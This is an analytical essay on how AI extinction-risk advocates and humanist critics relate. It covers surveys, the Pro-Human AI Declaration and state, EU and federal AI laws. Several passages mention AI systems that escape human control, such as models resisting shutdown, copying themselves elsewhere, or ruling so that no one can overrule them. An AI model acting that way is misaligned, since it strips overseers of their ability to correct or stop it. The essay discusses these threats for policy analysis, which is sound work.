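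### Contented AI minds in place of people

In another future, people stop having children, live out comfortable lives and leave the Earth to AI minds that are conscious and content. Nobody dies early or suffers. A total utilitarian might see no catastrophe, or even an improvement if there were many AI minds. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in a post written for Convergence Analysis, he adds that he does not mean to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*. That leaves open whether this future would destroy humanity's potential, though it does not commit him to welcoming it.

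Suppose everyone now alive has a full and pleasant life, but humanity then dies out and only other kinds of minds remain. Much of the catastrophic-risk camp would still call this a disaster, because they want human beings to survive, not just minds of some kind. An expected-value calculation that counts only existing people has the odd implication that the end of humanity would do little harm, except to those who wanted grandchildren or hoped their work would outlast them.

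Almost everyone who values human beings for their own sake would reject the replacement, apart from the few who embrace successionism. Humanists would find it harder to agree on why. A Catholic can say that God made people in his image, so contented machines are no substitute. A secular humanist who thinks moral worth comes from having experiences would have to accept that the machines have worth too. If someone had killed the people painlessly, she could object that this violated their rights. But here they chose not to have children, and she would not want a state to force them to. She could still regret the loss of human love and art, or appeal to Ord's idea that each generation should pass on what it inherited.

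### Comfort without control

Suppose AI systems run the world and keep everyone healthy, safe and free to see their friends, but nobody can overrule them any more. Many in the catastrophic-risk camp would count this as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody has died, because people have permanently lost control.

People who want humans to keep control would disagree about why it matters. Some want it mainly as insurance against a machine with bad goals, so decades of good treatment by the machine would gradually reassure them. Others want control so that people can change their minds about what is good. If machines had permanently enforced the values of Europe's rulers in 1700, slavery might never have ended. Bostrom's basic model would probably count this world as a success, because it measures only the length and quality of life. He could include the loss of self-government by giving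 life under the machines a lower quality.

Humanists who believe people should govern themselves would condemn this world on that ground alone, however kind the machines are. But some humanists care more about family, faith and friendship than about politics, and they would still have most of what they love. They might even prefer this world to one where people gave all the orders but nobody needed these humanists for anything.

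## Does attention to one set of harms crowd out the other?

Someone who ranks extinction first can still support a law on companion chatbots. The two causes compete only if attention to one leaves less for the other. Many critics think talk of extinction already distracts the public and governments from the harms AI is causing now. Most of these critics belong to the AI ethics camp, but Eisikovits made a humanist version of the complaint when he wrote that fanciful fears hide subtler harms.

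### The distraction argument

In a short form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of extinction fills much of the public debate about AI.
2. AI companies benefit from this talk, because it makes their products look powerful and turns regulators' attention to machines that do not exist yet.
3. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so whatever goes to extinction is lost to present harms.
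4. So present harms go unaddressed.

The journal Nature made a well-known version of the crowding-out argument in a 2023 editorial. The journal argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, told Nature that open letters from industry leaders draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

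In Prospect, Philip Ball applies the argument to September 2026. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a more than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years training the public to respond like this. He lists dangers that don't require superintelligence, including the theft of creative work, data centres' energy use, job losses and the power of an industry that seems to care less and less about privacy or democracy. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that basing regulations on "a future fantasy" would mean losing sight of where the real power lies.

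Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, argue that companies might welcome talk of losing control of AI. If AI stays controllable, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, everyone will be dead and profits won't matter. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible without changing anything it sells. But they overlook that people who fear extinction ask for a ban or a delay, and even a year's delay would cost a company a great deal of money long before any extinction.

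Loi and colleagues also say that longtermist calculations make it impossible to strike a fair balance with present harms. This is a good objection to someone who counts 10^16 future people, but not to Häggström or to Shulman and Thornley, whose case for prevention does not depend on those future people.

### Checking the premises

The crowding-out argument assumes first that warnings about extinction attract public attention, which was doubtful until recently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite years of open letters and summits. The assumption became easier to believe after Jacob Coxon's resignation, at least for a few weeks.

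*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the claim that companies benefit from talk of extinction. It divides the claim into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. For each effect, it examines whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

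ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear of AI and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Companies don't always steer discussion towards future harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Politicians have also dealt with present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

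Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that attention to one set of harms crowds out the other is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think this would achieve nothing.

Their analysis is strongest on causation, where the critics have offered little evidence. But their own evidence is mostly examples from 2023 and 2024, and a few bills cannot show how much time lawmakers would otherwise have spent on present harms. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he is not neutral.

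Events since then suggest that talk of extinction could help one AI company against its rivals even if it hurts the industry as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes political funds, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump, that attack "doomers" for holding back American progress. Companies would be unlikely to pay to discredit a story that helped them. But the same funds also accuse the doomers of promoting rules that favour Anthropic, whose early investors included some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors.

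The companies have also sent mixed signals. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that senior people expressed the same fears in private. But TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* notes that only a couple of weeks earlier, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had taken part in a meeting of G20 technology ministers where the US government promoted a "hands off" approach to regulation. These positions are compatible, since executives can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules that cost their companies little.

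### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the premise about limited attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

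Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms too.

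One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051). They found no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

Hoes does not seem to favour the catastrophic-risk camp, since she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result on social media. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance at that phrase but otherwise welcomes the finding.

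The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which frightened readers stop caring about bias. But participants rated each harm separately, so they didn't have to choose between harms, as anyone dividing a fixed budget must. They also saw the headlines only once, so we don't know what effect months of such coverage would have. We also learn little from the results about loneliness or loss of meaning, which may be easier to forget than unemployment.

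### Money and lawmakers' time

The experiments measure what readers think, so they cannot show whether foundations or governments neglect present harms. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* makes the same point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

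Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI.

This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show what that influence displaced. Only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright. If donors who fear extinction had not funded work on it, they might have given the money to malaria prevention rather than to groups that study biased software. To show crowding out, someone would need to find money or staff that moved from work on present harms to work on extinction, or compare similar governments that gave extinction different amounts of attention.

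California's record suggests that one legislature can address both sets of harms. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models and, about two weeks later, another on companion chatbots. A large state with a full-time legislature may find this easier than a small country with only a handful of officials who understand AI.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, describes another way one cause could harm the other. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field, and that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. On this account, some lawmakers reject anything they associate with the doomers, and that is a bigger problem than their lack of time. Her explanation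 fits the White House's hostility in September 2026 quite well, though nobody has tested whether other AI rules suffered as a result.

Attention to harms in some countries could also crowd out attention to harms in others. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people in poorer countries have good reason to ask whose lives the fear of extinction is meant to protect. Kenya, for example, had online misinformation wars even before language models. But the paper also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for these countries, so shifting attention from extinction to present harms would not be enough.

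### What the public fears most

Because poll results depend a great deal on the question, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In every one, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Wording mainly affected the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer if the pollster offers one.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), one of the five, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Another 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally.

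The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, and among those under 30 it rose from 61 to 73 percent. Worry about jobs therefore grew despite warnings of extinction, although it might have grown faster without them.

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction or human survival in four other polls in 2026. Jain (2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The fourth is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

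| Date in 2026 | Question, in substance | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13 to 15 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | The Blaze |
| Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
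| October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |

The most quoted figure, 73 percent, combines people who were "very" concerned with those who were "somewhat" concerned. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3 percent could reasonably be somewhat concerned without thinking it likely. The Argument also polled registered voters before the attack on Hugging Face, while the other pollsters asked adults after Coxon's resignation. The table is therefore poor evidence of whether fear of extinction rose over the year.

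People who compare extinction with other harms tend to rank it lower. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs and 54 percent that it would increase inequality. Sixty-two percent, and 67 percent of those under 50, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is very close to what humanists mean by enfeeblement. Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of this as of extinction.

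Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll in mid-September, found the same order. Support for safety rules was still high despite this greater fear of misuse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

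The pattern probably extends beyond the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Seismic, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Seismic found the public ranked existential risk lowest among worries about AI itself, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

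### How people can fear extinction and rank it low

People can worry seriously about AI and still rank other issues higher. They can report every worry in a poll about concern but have to choose among them in a poll about priorities. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not choose AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

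Jain's title says these voters don't care, which seems too harsh. Some may have ticked "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may believe their answer but doubt that any politician could do anything about it, so they vote on prices or health care, where they expect their vote to count.

Rating scales also hide how much worse extinction would be. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought extinction was less likely than immediate harms but rated its impact about the same, even though extinction would also end all employment. Someone who rates mass unemployment 8 out of 10 can't rate extinction higher than 10.

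Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and that people have no comparable memory of an AI takeover. The three explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from general psychology, and even if they are all true, they may not be the main reason voters care more about rent than about extinction.

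Opinions can change when people spend an hour on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

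Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change because the answers came in broad bands. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

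The study is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk by one of the researchers about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The researchers also did not ask about present harms, so the study cannot show whether the new worry replaced an old one.

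The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent of American voters had agreed with the same statement. The statement is easy to accept because respondents don't have to say what should become less of a priority.

### Do everyday harms distract from extinction?

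Some people make the opposite complaint, that concern about everyday harms draws attention away from a much larger danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, a reply to Nature's editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. So the harm AI already does is no reason to stop discussing whether it could do far worse. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about how they are connected.

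This is a valid reply to the editorial, which told people to stop talking about doomsday, but it doesn't show that attention to everyday harms has led people to neglect the risk of extinction.

There are a few signs that attention to catastrophic risk might have crowded out attention to other harms. A House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. Newsom vetoed the earlier Californian bill on catastrophic risk partly because it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. He also feared that the bill would burden California's AI companies, which may have mattered more to him.

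Present harms can also draw people's attention to AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A parent who comes to want regulation because of such a story might later support a regulator that also tests whether models resist shutdown.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh later did, that the social and political damage done by today's AI can make other existential risks worse. Some measures therefore help with both sets of harms, but many address only one, such as a rule against biased hiring software or a test of whether a model can copy itself. A regulator with ten inspectors would have to decide how many to assign to each set of harms.

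## What both camps ask governments to do

In 2026, many people asked for an AI regulator without agreeing on which harms it should deal with first. Their fullest list of demands is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March. The institute works mainly on catastrophic risk. According to Dawn, more than 30,000 people signed the institute's 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Pope Leo's encyclical, published in May 2026, also called for legal frameworks and a slower pace.

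### The meeting in New Orleans

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited them, and they did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the group included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, Trump supporters, and progressives who had once recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president.

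The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests end up dominating the meetings they attend. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry to a conference in Asilomar, California. The 23 principles written there won the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run competing AI companies.

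Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, opened the New Orleans meeting. According to Richardson, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes a "race to replace", in which companies offer AI as a substitute for human intimacy and labour and then pursue superintelligence to gain power. This cleverly joins the two worries by making a teenager's chatbot and a runaway superintelligence look like stages of one process. The participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and personal freedom.

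The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) credits the declaration's preamble to the institute alone. The preamble warns about jobs, democracy, childhood, family and faith, and about a fringe that wants to replace humanity, but it does not mention accidental extinction.

According to Hardin (2026) in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, coalition members drafted the principles in several workshops, and those at the New Orleans meeting ratified them. Even the least popular principle won 94 percent approval from those present. That is high for such a mixed group, but the hosts had chosen who attended. Signatories also commit only to the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed while noting that some provisions on liability and competition need more work, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, added its own supplement.

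The signatories from the catastrophic-risk camp include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy. Those closer to the humanists include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The list of organisations is less impressive than its length suggests, because it includes a photographer and a travel agent and names some bodies twice, but the teachers' union and the actors' union on it have real members and influence.

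Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but could not attend. She told Nguyen that her union could perhaps have pressed for child safety alone, but that lawmakers would find it harder to ignore several unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party.

### Sorting the 33 provisions

The table lists a provision under one camp if its wording mainly addresses that camp's fear, and under both if each camp would have its own reason to want it.

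| Fear it answers | Number | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 | No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures |
| Humanist fears | 16 | No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; Genuine Value Creation; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; Defense of Family and Community Bonds; Child Protection; Right to Grow; Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; No Behavioral Addiction; No AI Personhood; Liberty; Data Rights and Privacy; Psychological Privacy; AI Loyalty |
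| Both | 14 | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; Meaningful Human Control; Independent Oversight; Capability Honesty; No Corporate Welfare; Avoid Societal Lock-In; Trustworthiness; Avoiding Enfeeblement; No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability; Independent Safety Standards; No Regulatory Capture; Failure Transparency |

Only three provisions address loss of control alone, which is surprising in a document from an institute that campaigns on it. But those three are the most drastic. A ban on systems that "autonomously self-improve" would disrupt AI companies' plans far more than a requirement to label chatbots would. Several of the 16 humanist provisions, such as those on monopolies and personal data, would appeal at least as much to the AI ethics camp.

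Pre-Deployment Safety Testing belongs with the humanist provisions because it applies to chatbots and names suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and acute crises as the dangers. The catastrophic-risk camp has also asked for years that companies test models before releasing them, but a chatbot could pass tests for all of these dangers and still copy itself to another computer. The provision's phrase "other known harms" does leave room for more tests.

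Avoiding Enfeeblement is a doubtful case of the opposite kind. The catastrophic-risk camp should want it too, even though it sounds purely humanist, because an operator who no longer understands a system cannot tell when to switch it off. If we instead counted testing as serving both camps and enfeeblement as serving only the humanists, the totals would not change.

Personal Liability is the only provision where a fear from each camp appears in the same sentence. It would create criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

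### How far to trust the poll

The Future of Life Institute published a poll along with the declaration, reported in *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Eighty percent preferred a broad statement of the declaration's outlook, while 10 percent preferred a statement in favour of fast, lightly regulated development. Among people who had voted for Trump, 73 percent chose the declaration's outlook.

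The exact questions appear in Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), and they favour the sponsor. Voters first chose between six pairs of statements, most of which combined several ideas. In the pair on relationships, the first statement was that AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community, that children deserve extra protection and that AI should never pretend to be human. The second was that AI should be allowed to become a companion if users want it, and that strict limits on attachment would block useful tools. Neither statement suits a voter who wants to protect children but sees no harm in a widower talking to a chatbot. The first statement, which reflected the declaration's position, won by 73 to 15 percent.

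Voters then rated the principles one at a time. The questions mentioned no drawbacks, so they had little reason to object to most of them. Eight percent strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children, while only 1 or 2 percent strongly disagreed with most of the earlier principles about human control. The higher figure more likely reflects tired or careless answers than real support for exploiting children.

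The separate ratings are still useful for comparing principles. Sixty-nine percent strongly agreed that people must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and 66 percent strongly agreed with the principle against exploiting children. Only 45 percent strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists and the public support building it, and 24 percent were unsure.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, is a good check because it presented most of the policies with objections and offered alternatives.

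| Survey | Question, in substance | For the restriction | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support? | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
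| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows concern the same kind of ban, but support for it falls by two thirds when voters can choose mandatory standards instead. The ban covers more than superintelligence, so the drop does not directly contradict the Future of Life Institute's 69 percent. But it suggests that many people who endorse a ban mainly want someone to stop companies from doing as they please.

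The AI Policy Institute is not neutral either, but when it asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, support stayed between 59 and 78 percent. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group that later signed the declaration, tried to word its own survey neutrally and still found that most Americans wanted robust regulation. Some respondents accused it of favouring the AI industry. Most voters therefore probably do want more control over AI, as the Future of Life Institute's poll found, but that poll exaggerates the margin and cannot show which kind of control they would choose.

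### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute had published a much shorter text, *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The declaration's provision against a superintelligence race repeats this demand almost word for word. The statement has 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Meghan, Bannon and Hinton among the statement's supporters.

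The condition about scientific consensus addresses the fear of losing control, and scientists could one day satisfy it. The condition about public support would then still let people refuse even safe superintelligence because they did not want machines to do all their work. A humanist who accepted only the scientific condition would have no veto once it was met.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects the supporters' reasons, which differ widely. Russell asked for adequate safety measures because the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also says he signed because of the risk that everyone dies. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said the pursuit of superintelligence threatens the foundations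 of our common humanity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements.

The statement is weaker as a shared demand because it does not address Gordon-Levitt's complaint. The products he dislikes already exist and are not superintelligent, so they would stay on sale even if the prohibition were perfectly enforced. The declaration adds rules for ordinary chatbots to fill this gap. However, its preamble omits possible human extinction, which the statement's introduction lists alongside losses of dignity and liberty.

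Tegmark's summary of the institute's October poll shows why campaigners' summaries need checking. Only 5 percent of Americans in the poll supported the current state of unregulated development, and Tegmark announced that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of that 95 percent may have had no opinion. In the poll, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until it is safe and controllable.

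### One rule, two reasons

Suppose a company must pay an outside laboratory to test each new model before release. One tester checks whether the model tries to avoid being shut down, and another checks how it replies to a depressed 15-year-old. Parliament can require the tests, authorize inspections of the company and penalize lying without deciding which danger is worse. The two camps would argue about which tests to run and how much to spend on each, but both would need an outside laboratory to run them.

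Liability works in a similar way. A court that awards damages decides what happened, who caused it and how much the victim lost, without having to rank that loss against human extinction. But liability works less well for very large and very subtle harms. Nobody could sue after extinction, so the catastrophic-risk camp also needs rules that apply before a disaster. And a court is unlikely to compensate a woman because her friends have gradually stopped asking for her advice. Liability is most useful for harms in between, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or a chatbot that encourages a child to starve.

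Requiring that a person be able to override the system also serves both motives, because people can want control as insurance or for the sake of self-government.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls arrangements like these incompletely theorised agreements. The parties agree on what to do but disagree about the deeper reason for it, or leave that reason open. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around it, recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on the list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

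Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They were writing about the divide between scholars who focus on AI's near-term problems and those who focus on its long-term ones, which only partly matches the two camps here. They recommend setting a theoretical disagreement aside when it looks intractable and a practical problem needs urgent action. Both conditions seem to hold in this case, since philosophers will not settle the basis of human worth before the next generation of models arrives.

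One of their examples fits the declaration especially well. Someone worried about present-day surveillance and manipulation wants rules that protect citizens' independence of mind, and someone worried about the distant future wants the same rules because a government or company that could shape everyone's opinions might make its own values permanent.

Stix and Maas also offer historical reasons to cooperate. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas argue, missed a chance to shape policy. A few selected cases cannot prove that unity works, and the missile treaty also needed two governments that wanted it.

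They warn that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out where their agreement ends. They also regard these agreements as stopgaps, since a quick deal may cut short a conversation that would have produced a better policy. Their most serious warning is that people may agree on a vague phrase, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything, and so give up the debate about principles without gaining a policy.

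The declaration only partly avoids this danger. A requirement to label AI-generated content is close to a workable rule, but "Genuine Value Creation" could mean almost anything. Even the off-switch is ambiguous. AI Policy Institute explains that researchers have at least three kinds of control in mind: restricting access to specialised chips, having the company withdraw or limit a model it is running, and cutting a data centre's power or network connection. Cutting the power at one data centre will not stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. A law would have to specify which of these controls a company must have and how it must prove that they work.

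### California and New York

In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom signed two laws that address some of each camp's concerns, SB 53 on catastrophic risk and SB 243 on companion chatbots. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These include the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. But each company writes its own plan, and the law gives the state no power to stop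 a release.

SB 243 regulates how companion chatbots behave. If a reasonable person could mistake a chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is not one. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a child, they must also tell the child at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law deals with the danger of suicide better than with the loss of friendship, because it does not stop a child from spending every evening with a chatbot.

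New York has a similar pair of laws. Since November 2025, the state has required AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the act in December 2025.

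### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for both sets of harms. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to do so, and most systems that read emotions at work or in schools. These bans clearly express a principle humanists support, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm, which is difficult if a companion app makes its users only slightly lonelier each month.

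The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These models are classed as having "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines was to begin a year later.

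A voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The same assessment can therefore cover loss of control, which alarms the catastrophic-risk camp, and harmful manipulation, which alarms humanists. Of the measures now in force, this is probably the closest to the imagined laboratory with two testers.

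### Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft borrows California's general approach and adds independent auditors, who would examine each large developer every six months with full access to its records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

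For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how developers build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the laws on frontier (most capable) models in California, New York and Illinois. State rules on companion chatbots would probably survive because they concern use. The catastrophic-risk camp would therefore exchange its state laws for a federal one, while humanists would keep theirs and gain little.

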